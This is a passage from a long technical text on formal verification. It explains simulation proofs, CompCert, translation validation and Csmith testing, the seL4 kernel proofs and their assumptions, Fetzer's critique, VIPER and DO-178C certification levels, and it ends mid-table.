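The usual way to prove such a theorem is by simulation. One defines a relation between the states of the source program and those of its translation, then shows that, from related states, each source step has matching steps in the translation that lead to related states again. John McCarthy and James Painter published the first compiler proof, for arithmetic expressions, in 1967, and Milner and Richard Weyhrauch checked it by machine in 1972.

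The source language here has variables, + and ×. At each step, the program carries out an operator if it has numbers on both sides, and otherwise replaces the leftmost variable with its value. The target is a machine with a stack of numbers. LOAD x puts the value of x on top of the stack, while ADD and MUL take off the top two numbers and put back their sum or product. The compiler follows four rules:

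- For a variable x, output LOAD x.
- For a + b, output the code for a, then the code for b, then ADD.
- For a × b, do the same with MUL at the end.
- For a number, output nothing. (Numbers appear only after the calculation has begun.)

With x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, the expression x + y × z runs as follows:

| Source expression | Stack, bottom to top | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|
| x + y × z | empty | LOAD x, LOAD y, LOAD z, MUL, ADD |
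| 2 + y × z | 2 | LOAD y, LOAD z, MUL, ADD |
| 2 + 3 × z | 2, 3 | LOAD z, MUL, ADD |
| 2 + 3 × 4 | 2, 3, 4 | MUL, ADD |
| 2 + 12 | 2, 12 | ADD |
| 14 | 14 | none |

In every row, the numbers in the expression, read from left to right, are the numbers on the stack, and the remaining instructions are exactly what the compiler would output for the expression in its current form. These two conditions make up the relation.

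The proof needs only two cases to cover expressions of any length, because the source language has only two kinds of step. When a step replaces a variable with its value, every number in the expression is to the left of that variable. The next instruction is the matching LOAD, which puts the new number on top of the stack, as the relation requires. When a step applies an operator, the operator's two numbers are the rightmost in the expression and therefore the top two on the stack, and the next instruction is the matching ADD or MUL. The relation holds at the start and each step preserves it, so it still holds when only the answer remains.

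If the compiler has a mistake, the author cannot finish one of the cases in the proof. Suppose the language also had subtraction, and the compiler output the code for b before the code for a when compiling a − b. For x − y, the source program would look up x first, while the machine would load y first. The stack would no longer match the expression, and with x = 2 and y = 3, the machine would calculate 3 − 2 instead of 2 − 3.

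If the language had division, a source program could reach 5 / 0, for which the language defines no step. The simulation only has to match steps the source program takes, so the proof doesn't constrain what the machine does after that point. The exception in CompCert's theorem arises this way.

In CompCert, a state also includes the memory and the pending function calls, and matching steps must perform the same input and output. One source step may correspond to several target steps or to none. The proof must rule out an endless series of source steps with no target steps, because otherwise a source program that runs forever could match a translation that has stopped.

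Simulation goes from source to target, but users want to know the reverse, that the source allows whatever the compiled program does. In CompCert this follows because the target language is deterministic. The compiled program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, so that behaviour must be the one that matches the source.

### Fifteen proofs in a row

CompCert translates C to assembly code in 15 passes, using eight intermediate languages. An early pass reduces all of C's loops to one simple kind. Later passes choose processor instructions, remove repeated calculations, assign registers and lay out each function's memory. Every pass has its own proof of semantic preservation.

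These proofs are easy to combine. Suppose one pass translates S into I, and the next translates I into T. If S has a behaviour B that is not wrong, then I has B too, by the first pass's proof. Because B is not wrong, the second pass's proof applies to I, so T also has B. The same argument combines the proofs for all 15 passes.

As a result, nobody has to keep the whole proof in mind. Someone who changes one pass needs to understand only that pass's proof and its input and output languages. In 2009 most of the intermediate languages took 300 to 600 lines each to define, and each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines to specify and prove. The definitions also record what neighbouring passes may assume. If a change breaks one of these assumptions, Rocq rejects the proof.

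The final theorem also leaves out the intermediate languages and mentions only C and assembly code. If an intermediate language is defined oddly, the theorem still holds, because the passes on both sides use the same definition. Of the language definitions, users have to trust only those of C and assembly code.

By 2009 the project had 42,000 lines of Rocq code and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of the lines, or about 5,900, and the semantics of the languages 10 per cent. The remaining 76 per cent were proofs, on average more than five lines for each line of the compiler. Leroy found that, besides the optimisations, many translations considered obvious in the literature were surprisingly difficult to prove correct.

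CompCert uses compilation techniques from textbooks of the early 1990s. According to the manual, programs it compiles generally run twice as fast as those compiled by GCC without optimisation, and about 10 per cent slower than those compiled at GCC's first level of optimisation. Programs with heavy matrix calculations fare worse because CompCert does not yet optimise loops.

### Checking a colouring

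Leroy's team did not prove every algorithm. Midway through compilation, a program may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, the fast storage places in which it calculates. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time. Take these five lines:

1. a ← input
2. b ← a + 1
3. c ← a × b
4. d ← c − b
5. output d

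After line 2 the program still needs both a and b, so they must have different registers. After line 3 it needs b and c but no longer a. Compiler writers draw a graph that joins each pair of conflicting variables, then treat the registers as colours and give joined variables different colours. Here two registers are enough, with R1 for a, c and d, and R2 for b.

Good colourings of large graphs are hard to find, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. CompCert used one by Lal George and Andrew Appel that Leroy considered difficult to prove correct. His team wrote it as unverified code in the general-purpose language OCaml, then wrote a small checker in Rocq and proved the checker correct instead. The checker tests whether conflicting variables have different registers and whether each register is the right kind for its variable.

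Suppose the rule of thumb proposes R2 for both b and c. Line 3 would overwrite b, and line 4 would calculate c − c, which is always 0. The checker finds that two conflicting variables share R2 and stops the compilation. A bug in the rule of thumb can therefore make compilation fail, but it cannot produce a wrong program.

This is translation validation, in which a program checks the output of each run, so nobody has to prove the translator correct. It resembles checking the certificates that solvers supply. An unverified compiler with a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, provided the user runs only code the checker accepts. For whole programs, no checker can recognise every correct translation, so it may reject good code. The conditions for a valid colouring, however, are simple enough to test completely.

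The team still had to prove that a valid colouring leads to a correct program, and did so by another simulation. One might expect the relation to require that every variable's value is in its register. That fails after line 3, when R1 contains c and has lost a. The relation that works is

R(v) = R′(φ(v)) for every variable v that the program still needs,

where R(v) is the value of v in the original program, φ(v) is the register assigned to it, and R′ gives the contents of the registers. Leroy was pleased to find that the textbook rules for drawing the graph are the minimum needed to preserve this relation.

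Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy later applied the method to instruction reordering. According to CompCert's news page, version 2.0, released in June 2013, had a new register allocator that also relied on checking the output afterwards.

### Hunting for bugs with random programs

Yang and colleagues found the bug in Ubuntu's compiler with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a number calculated from the program's final data. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

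The difficulty was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and 52 more cases in which a compiler may choose between several results. If a program depends on any of these, a disagreement between compilers is not evidence of a bug. Csmith therefore tracks what each pointer may point to as it generates a program, and discards any fragment that might be unsafe. For errors that depend on the data, such as overflow, it adds run-time checks.

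The researchers tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers rated 25 of the bugs serious enough to hold up a release. The bugs in GCC and LLVM were spread over the stages of compilation as follows:

| Stage | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reading the C text) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (most optimisations) | 49 | 75 |
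| Back end (producing machine code) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

The most common cause was a sound optimisation whose conditions the compiler had not checked properly. For example, a compiler can shorten the test "x equals c or x is less than d" to "x is less than d" if c is less than d. LLVM wrongly did this for c = 0 and d = −3 because it compared them as unsigned numbers, which made −3 a huge positive value. Makers of critical software often compile without optimisation, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even then.

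Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert for about six years of processor time. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unproved part of its front end. In one, CompCert mishandled a comparison with −1, so the compiled code returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves stack memory holds a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but CompCert put −44,432 there. The proof was valid, but the description it relied on left out that limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, rejected the instruction, so the error didn't lead to a faulty program.

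Testing with Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved passes. Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of the bug reports, and by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert is much smaller than GCC and optimises less, which leaves fewer places for bugs. But TCC, a simple compiler that hardly optimises at all, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM, so simplicity alone cannot explain the result. The six years of testing covered only part of C, because the programs Csmith generated at that time contained no strings, fractional numbers or recursion and never allocated memory while running.

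### What users of CompCert still have to trust

Csmith's results suggested that CompCert's remaining errors would be in its trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé examined that base part by part in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), covering the official releases and two research versions with extra optimisations.

A C file first goes through an external preprocessor, which merges files and expands abbreviations. CompCert's parser, which turns the text into a tree, has had a proof since 2014, and its type checker has had one since 2015. An unproved step between them simplifies the tree. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a program with two arrays called t, one of 3 bytes and one of 4. The program declares a third array that should be as large as the nearer t, which has 4 bytes, but CompCert made it 3 bytes long because it misapplied the rule for which array a name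 refers to.

CompCert's semantics of C may also differ from the C standard, which is written in English, or from the semantics in another tool. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the seL4 operating system kernel, gives this as a reason for checking GCC's output instead of using CompCert. The seL4 proofs use a different logic from CompCert's, and nobody can be certain that the two semantics of C agree. CompCert also assumes that a program's requests for memory never fail. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for a failed request, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

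A step called extraction lets the compiler run outside Rocq by removing the proofs and rewriting the algorithms in OCaml. Both this step and OCaml's compiler, which translates the result, are in the trusted base. OCaml normally stops a program from confusing different kinds of data, but Rocq allows some definitions that OCaml would reject, and extraction turns this protection off for them. CompCert may be the only large project that depends on extraction, so extraction gets little testing. Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless know of no extraction bug that made CompCert produce wrong code.

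Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018) built *Œuf*, a proved compiler from a small part of Rocq's language to assembly code, so programs written in that part need no extraction. They used it to compile a program that computes SHA-256, a standard kind of digital fingerprint. Œuf itself still has to be extracted, because it relies on CompCert, which contains unproved OCaml code.

CompCert's calls to hand-written OCaml code, such as the register colouring, carry a subtler risk. In Rocq, as in mathematics, a function always returns the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return 1 the first time and 2 the next. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short program that calls such a function twice. Rocq proves that the two results are equal, yet they differ on every run. CompCert's register allocator keeps some data between calls. This could cause harm only if CompCert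 ran the allocator twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Most of the listed bugs come from the end of the process, where unproved OCaml code takes the data structure produced by the proved passes, expands some compound instructions into simpler ones, and prints everything as text. One research version printed "and" where the data structure had "nand", its negation. The official version printed the inputs of some rare instructions in the wrong order. On four kinds of processor, a mistake in the code for copying memory silently produced wrong programs.

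Some descriptions of the compound instructions were also wrong, because they omitted registers that the instructions overwrite. This did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that someone could have added a common optimisation that uses one of those registers, proved it correct, and still got a compiler that produces wrong code. Rocq would have accepted the proof because the false description was one of its assumptions.

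An external assembler then turns the text into binary, and an external linker joins it with other files. Since version 2.7 (2016), the proof has covered programs whose files CompCert compiled separately. It does not cover files from another compiler, which may follow different conventions about where to put a function's inputs.

None of the bugs on the list was in the proved part. Monniaux and Boulmé note that researchers have worked hard on removing extraction and axioms from the trusted base, though nobody had found a bug in either. They think that checking CompCert's processor descriptions against real processors and systematically testing every instruction it prints would improve reliability more.

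### CakeML, which compiles itself inside the logic

CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, needs neither extraction nor OCaml. Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in 2014. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in the logic of HOL4, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition. They proved that for every program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves as p does, except that it may stop early if memory runs out.

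The compiler's own source text is also a program p. The team had HOL4 calculate compile(p) for it by applying the rules of logic. This is far slower than running a program, but it produces a theorem that the result is a particular string of bytes. Together with the general theorem, this proves that those bytes are a correct CakeML compiler. No other compiler translates the source, so Thompson's trick cannot enter that way, though HOL4 itself still runs on software that an ordinary compiler produced. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, gets its machine code in the same way as the CakeML compiler.

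Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this route is safer overall. A compiler that produces machine code directly needs exact descriptions of the processor and of the operating system's conventions, and these are hard to get right. CakeML also had a bug in which a number was too large for its instruction, on a MIPS processor. OCaml's code generator, by contrast, has been tested through years of everyday use. CompCert's record supports their view, since bugs turned up in its processor descriptions but not in extraction. But that record covers only accidental bugs, and having fewer unproved tools in the chain helps against a deliberate attack.

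### Engines and aircraft

Airbus took an early interest in CompCert. In 2012 Ricardo Bedin França, Jean Souyris of Airbus and members of Leroy's team published trials of CompCert on flight-control code that a program had generated from engineers' diagrams. They wanted to know whether a proof could justify using optimisations in software at the highest level of criticality, and they compared the worst-case running times of code compiled by CompCert with those of code from the compiler then in use.

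The German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used CompCert to compile the control software for emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations. In 2018 Daniel Kästner and colleagues described how they had qualified the compiler for a system certified under IEC 60880, a standard for safety software in nuclear plants. Qualifying a tool means showing that people can rely on it for a particular purpose.

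Aviation followed early in 2026, with the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional propeller airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announces that, for the first time, makers of critical avionics software can claim certification credit for using a compiler. Formal verification of the C code can now replace some of the tests of the compiled program. AbsInt, the German company that has sold CompCert since 2014, did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus.

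Development continues at a modest pace. Version 3.16, released in September 2025, added support for code that can run at any memory address, and version 3.17 followed in February 2026 with minor fixes. Anyone can read and recheck the Rocq definitions and proofs, which CompCert (2025) publishes with comments.

According to the manual, about 90 per cent of CompCert's algorithms are proved correct. The unproved remainder includes the simplification of the C text, assembling and linking. In its announcement, AbsInt makes the broader claim that the machine code is proven to conform exactly to the semantics of the C program. AbsInt sells a separate tool for assembling and linking, Valex, which compares each program's final binary code with the assembly code that CompCert produced.

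## How far down does the proof of an operating system kernel reach?

A correctly compiled flight-control program can still fail if another program on the same computer overwrites its memory. The operating system kernel is meant to prevent this. The kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can disturb every program on the machine.

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the functions that need such access. It shares out memory and processor time and carries messages between programs. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it, like ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology, and the University of New South Wales removed the last "sorry" from its correctness proof on 29 July 2009. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists national security systems among its uses, and electric cars that the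 Chinese maker NIO launched in 2024.

### One kernel, described three times

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, all of them in the logic of Isabelle. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give their sizes:

| Description | What it contains | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | what each request to the kernel does, in terms of sets, lists and functions | 4,900 |
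| Executable specification | how the kernel does it, translated automatically from a 5,700-line prototype in the language Haskell | 13,000 |
| C code | the working kernel, 8,700 lines of C, read in through a formal semantics of C | 15,000 |

Refinement is a proof that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. For example, the kernel's scheduler decides which thread runs next. Suppose threads A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and thread C is waiting for a message. The abstract specification lets the kernel choose A, B or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification searches one queue per priority, from the highest down, and takes the first ready thread, which is A. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers. The abstract specification permits A, so the refinement holds here.

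The proof would also hold for a kernel that always chose the idle thread and never did any work. Anyone who needs the priority rule has to rely on the executable specification, which states it.

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between abstract states σ and detailed states s, and showed that

if R(σ, s) holds and s can step to s′, then σ can step to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

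CompCert's proofs match steps in the opposite direction from seL4's, so they need an extra argument to reverse the result. The seL4 proof doesn't need this argument because it starts from what the C code can do. The seL4 team proved one refinement between the C code and the executable specification and another between the two specifications. These refinements combine in the same way as the proofs of CompCert's passes.

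In the model, a program running on the kernel can change any data it can access, at any time and in any way. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that every request to the kernel eventually returns and that no badly formed request can crash the kernel, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

### Why invariants took most of the effort

An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every kernel operation. When the scheduler takes thread A from a queue, it follows a pointer to a block of memory and reads whether A is ready. If another part of the kernel had deleted A and reused the block for a table of memory addresses, the scheduler would read an address as if it described a thread. The proof therefore needs the invariant that every entry in a queue points to an existing thread. The team had to show that every operation preserves this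 invariant, even those unrelated to scheduling.

Proving more than 150 invariants took Klein and colleagues 80 per cent of the effort in the refinement between the two specifications. Some invariants are simple, such as that no object lies at address 0. The hardest justify shortcuts in the code, and the best example is the reuse of memory.

A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and what the holder may do with it. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which. Before it reuses a region of memory, it has to be sure that nothing still points into the region. Searching the whole memory would take far too long, so it only checks whether the capability for the region has any children in the tree, which takes one pointer comparison. Three invariants, slightly simplified here, make that enough:

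1. If an object refers to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside a region descends from the capability for that region.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y leads back to x, directly or indirectly.

If the region's capability has no children, then by the second invariant no capability to any object in the region exists. By the first, those objects don't refer to anything. By the third, nothing refers to them, because an object must lead back to whatever refers to it. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. The team also had to prove that reusing it preserves all three invariants.

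Every operation must be proved to preserve every invariant, so the work grows faster than the kernel. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. Dividing a system into independent modules would help, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely. Mainstream kernels are about a thousand times larger. If their specifications were larger in proportion, the same method would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years, even with the tools already built.

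### Person-years and bugs

The figures from 2009 are these:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and language models that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | under 3 |

The proof was 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for each line of C code. Klein and colleagues expected that a second, similar kernel would take 8 person-years in total, about twice their estimate for writing one by ordinary methods with no assurance.

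Students using the kernel and engineers moving it to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For instance, the processor's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for 0.

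None of the 144 were flaws in algorithms, because the earlier refinement step had already caught those. That step led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes corrected bugs such as a missing check on a user's input, and the rest made the proof easier.

Unlike at Darlington, a change to seL4 does not require repeating the whole verification. The effort depends on how many invariants the change affects. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A new kind of single-use capability altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants, and proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and they now exceed a million.

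### From C to the binary

At first the proof stopped at the C code, and users had to trust GCC to compile it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic check of the compiled kernel, a form of translation validation. A tool converts the machine code of each function in the finished binary into a graph of simple operations. The meaning of each instruction comes from a mathematical model of Arm processors, built at Cambridge in the proof assistant HOL4. A second tool converts the C semantics from the Isabelle proof into the same kind of graph. Solvers then search, function by function, for an input on which the two versions differ.

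Suppose the C code divides a 32-bit signed integer x by 2, and the compiler replaces the division with a faster instruction that shifts the bits of x one place to the right. For x = 6, both give 3. For x = −1, division in C gives 0 but the shift gives −1, so a solver comparing the two would report x = −1 as a counterexample. Real compilers add 1 to negative numbers before shifting, and the solver then finds no difference for any of the 2^32 possible values. Loops also need a proof by induction, because a solver cannot check an unlimited number of iterations one by one.

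The check removes GCC and the linker from the trusted base but adds the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. Solvers can be wrong, as the bug in cvc5 showed. Klein and colleagues also say that the result is not, strictly speaking, a single theorem in Isabelle. Still, if GCC mistranslated the kernel, the error could now do harm only if the solvers also missed it.

The team also had practical reasons for not using CompCert, besides the differences in logic and C semantics. When a developer made seL4 compile with it around 2012, the kernel ran more slowly. Compiling with CompCert also exposed a fault outside the verified code. A 4,096-byte structure had to fit within a single page of memory, but nothing in the program guaranteed this, and GCC had happened to place it correctly.

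A deeper obstacle is that CompCert's theorem covers only programs with no undefined behaviour. The C standard assumes that an operating system will supply memory, but a kernel has to provide that memory itself, partly by doing things the standard leaves undefined. The seL4 team doubted that it could ever prove CompCert's condition for a kernel. Checking GCC's output is easier because the check only has to show that GCC compiled this one program correctly.

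A separate tool calculated the longest time each system call can take. That analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing the timing of its instructions, and Heiser's group has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

### Security properties on top

The abstract specification could still describe an insecure kernel. The team therefore proved separately that, without authorisation, no program can change data (integrity), learn another program's information (confidentiality) or deprive another program of its resources (availability). These proofs took far less effort than the first one because they deal with the specification instead of the C code.

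Refinement preserves integrity down to the code, but it doesn't always preserve confidentiality. If a specification lets a system call return any number, a program that returns another user's password satisfies it, since the password is a number. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues on the seL4 team therefore replaced such free choices in the specification, including the scheduler's, with definite rules before proving that information does not leak.

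The theorems also depend on how people configure the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between the scheduler's "domains", which are groups of threads that run in fixed time slots. For some versions, a verified program sets up the capabilities from a written description, so an engineer can check that description instead of the running system.

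### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of what remains to be trusted:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code, which enter and leave the kernel and operate the hardware directly.
- The processor, which must behave as the model describes.
- The management of caches (fast copies of memory) and of the processor's store of address translations. The proof assumes that it has no effect on what the kernel does.
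- About 1,200 lines of boot code, which run before the kernel reaches the state where the proof begins.
- Part of the reasoning about how the kernel reaches its own memory, where people had to list the necessary conditions themselves and Isabelle could not tell whether the list was complete.
- Devices that write to memory without going through the processor. The system must have none, or their drivers must keep them from overwriting the kernel.
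- For confidentiality only, that secrets leak through no channel missing from the model. The foundation knows this to be false, because programs can infer secrets from timing.

In July 2026 the third assumption failed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a way to crash every earlier version on 32-bit Arm processors, except where the kernel ran in hypervisor mode, a setting for hosting other operating systems. A program with a capability to a page of memory could invalidate the page's address by removing the table that defined it, then ask the kernel to clear the page from the cache. The kernel did not check whether the address was still valid, so the processor raised an error inside the kernel and the system stopped. Verified versions crashed too, because the proof assumed that clearing the cache could not fail. The usual toolkits for building systems on seL4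 never give their components the capabilities this attack needs.

Later in 2026 the developers released version 17.0.0 after auditing the code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

The foundation says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code. That is a remarkable record for about 10,000 lines in such wide use, but it depends partly on how failures are classified. The cache crash counts as a failed assumption rather than a defect in the verified code, although the operator's system stops either way. The record is most useful for deciding where to test further.

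### Which versions have a proof in 2026

The proofs apply to particular processors and build settings. This is the position for the standard kernel, from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later announcements:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
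| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes, completed in 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes | no | no |

The last entry for RISC-V comes from *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the university group that created the kernel. The binary check appears in the foundation's own list only for 32-bit Arm. A newer variant of the kernel can limit how much processor time each task uses, which matters when a critical control loop shares a processor with less important work. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the proof that this variant's C code is correct on RISC-V. The same proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

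All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on one processor core, although most modern processors have several. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but adds in a footnote "only when running on a single core". With several cores, two kernel operations can change the same data at once, which breaks the assumption that each finishes before the next begins. The unproved multicore versions have had the kind of fault that the proof rules out in the verified versions. *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2024) fixed a crash in one of them caused by following a pointer to address 0. The developers now plan to verify a "multikernel", which gives each core its own copy of the kernel, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

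### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this isolation on real aircraft. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, a team led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 kept groups of programs in separate partitions, one of which ran Linux and the camera software.

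In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks, the source code and full administrator rights inside the camera partition. They could crash the partition but could not escape it or disturb the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems, but the aircraft completed the flight safely, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. At the DEF CON hackers' conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and according to Heiser nobody managed it.

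The exercise tested whether engineers could configure a real helicopter so that the theorem's conditions held. If the kernel had no proof, six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence that it was secure. Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified, so the attackers' failure suggests that isolation can protect the critical parts even when the rest is unverified.

### Fetzer's argument

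The philosopher James Fetzer would have said that no theorem could promise the helicopter's safety. In 1988 he argued in *Program verification* that a generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". The following year the logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the furious exchange that followed. Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had reduced his case to three claims:

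1. Program verification aims to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of a program.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but impossible for programs, which machines can execute.
3. Trying to guarantee reliability when no guarantee is possible gains little and may lose much.

Fetzer accepted this summary as long as the first claim described the verifiers' view and not his own.

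Many verifiers denied holding that view. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, called it an error to say that verification promises an absolute guarantee. But Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had expressed such a view before Fetzer criticized it, writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by pure deduction. Some of this confidence remains. Heiser writes that for whatever is proved, users of seL4 "only have to trust mathematics", and mentions the proof's assumptions and the hardware in brackets.

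The argument depends on the second claim. Fetzer's reason for it is that a computer is a physical system, and people can know how physical systems behave only through observation, which always leaves some uncertainty. An algorithm, by contrast, is an abstract object, so a proof can establish its properties with certainty. Barwise agrees that a proof concerns a mathematical model and never the machine itself, but replies that the same is true whenever anyone applies mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model and then needs evidence that the model fits the bridge. The seL4 proof supports the prediction that the kernel will do only what its specification allows, provided that the processor, the assembly code and the other items on the list behave as the model describes. The cache crash of 2026 did not refute this prediction, because one of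 its conditions was false.

Barwise thinks that models of computers are better than most, since people designed the machines and know how they work. He also remarks that approximately true assumptions lead to approximately true conclusions if the world is continuous enough. Software lacks this continuity. A bridge slightly heavier than its model will bend slightly more than predicted, but one limit missing from CompCert's description of the PowerPC led the compiler to produce an instruction that cannot exist. Fetzer's warning therefore applies more strongly to programs than to bridges, though it concerns the evidence for the model and gives no reason to do without the proof.

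Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. If the specification is always true, any program running on any hardware meets it, and the proof takes one line. This refutes Fetzer's claim of impossibility if "impossible" is taken literally. But such a specification guarantees nothing, so the argument does not address Fetzer's real concern.

The third claim fails if conditional predictions are useful, and the 144 bugs in seL4's C code suggest that they are. Fetzer was right that a false belief in guarantees can do harm, and a British microprocessor soon provided an example.

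### VIPER

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER, a deliberately simple 32-bit microprocessor for safety-critical work. The designers described it at several levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction does. Below it were a model of the steps within an instruction, a "block model" of the main components, and finally the circuits. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the model of the steps agrees with the specification. She completed only part of the proof for the block model. No formal proof linked the block model to the circuits, which the laboratory checked by extensive simulation.

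The publicity went further, presenting VIPER as a commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it. Cohn objected to such language in print, pointing out that a proof can relate one description of a device to another, but that no one can prove theorems about the physical chip or its designers' intentions. A 1990 review that NASA commissioned from the American company Computational Logic concluded that the engineers had simulated and checked VIPER thoroughly but had not formally verified it.

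Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed the technology, found few buyers. In 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented what had been proved. The ministry denied the charge. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, where a judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof of a chip's design.

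## What does aviation certification require, and what may a proof replace?

Aviation authorities must judge the evidence about software before they approve a new airliner, whereas no court ever ruled on what VIPER's proof was worth. The authorities work from DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2011. EUROCAE's edition, ED-12C, has the same content. The series began in 1982, and the previous edition, DO-178B, dates from 1992.

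Strictly speaking, nobody certifies software. As Cofer explains in *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), the authority certifies an aircraft, including the "software aspects" of its design. DO-178C does not tell developers how to write a program. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and leaves the method open. The number of objectives depends on the design assurance level, which follows from the worst that a fault in the software could do:

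| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | major loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | minor nuisance to the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | none | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. One is a stricter rule about testing, and the other concerns machine code that nobody can trace back to a line of source. The levels differ more in how much must be checked independently, meaning by someone other than the author. Joyce (2011) reports in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that DO-178B already had 66 objectives at level A, and adds that it is not a safety standard. Safety engineers decide what the system must do, and DO-178C deals with whether the software does it.

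### One requirement from top to bottom

The standard divides the description of a program into tiers. Take a simplified rule for thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing:

| Tier | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The reversers must not open in flight. |
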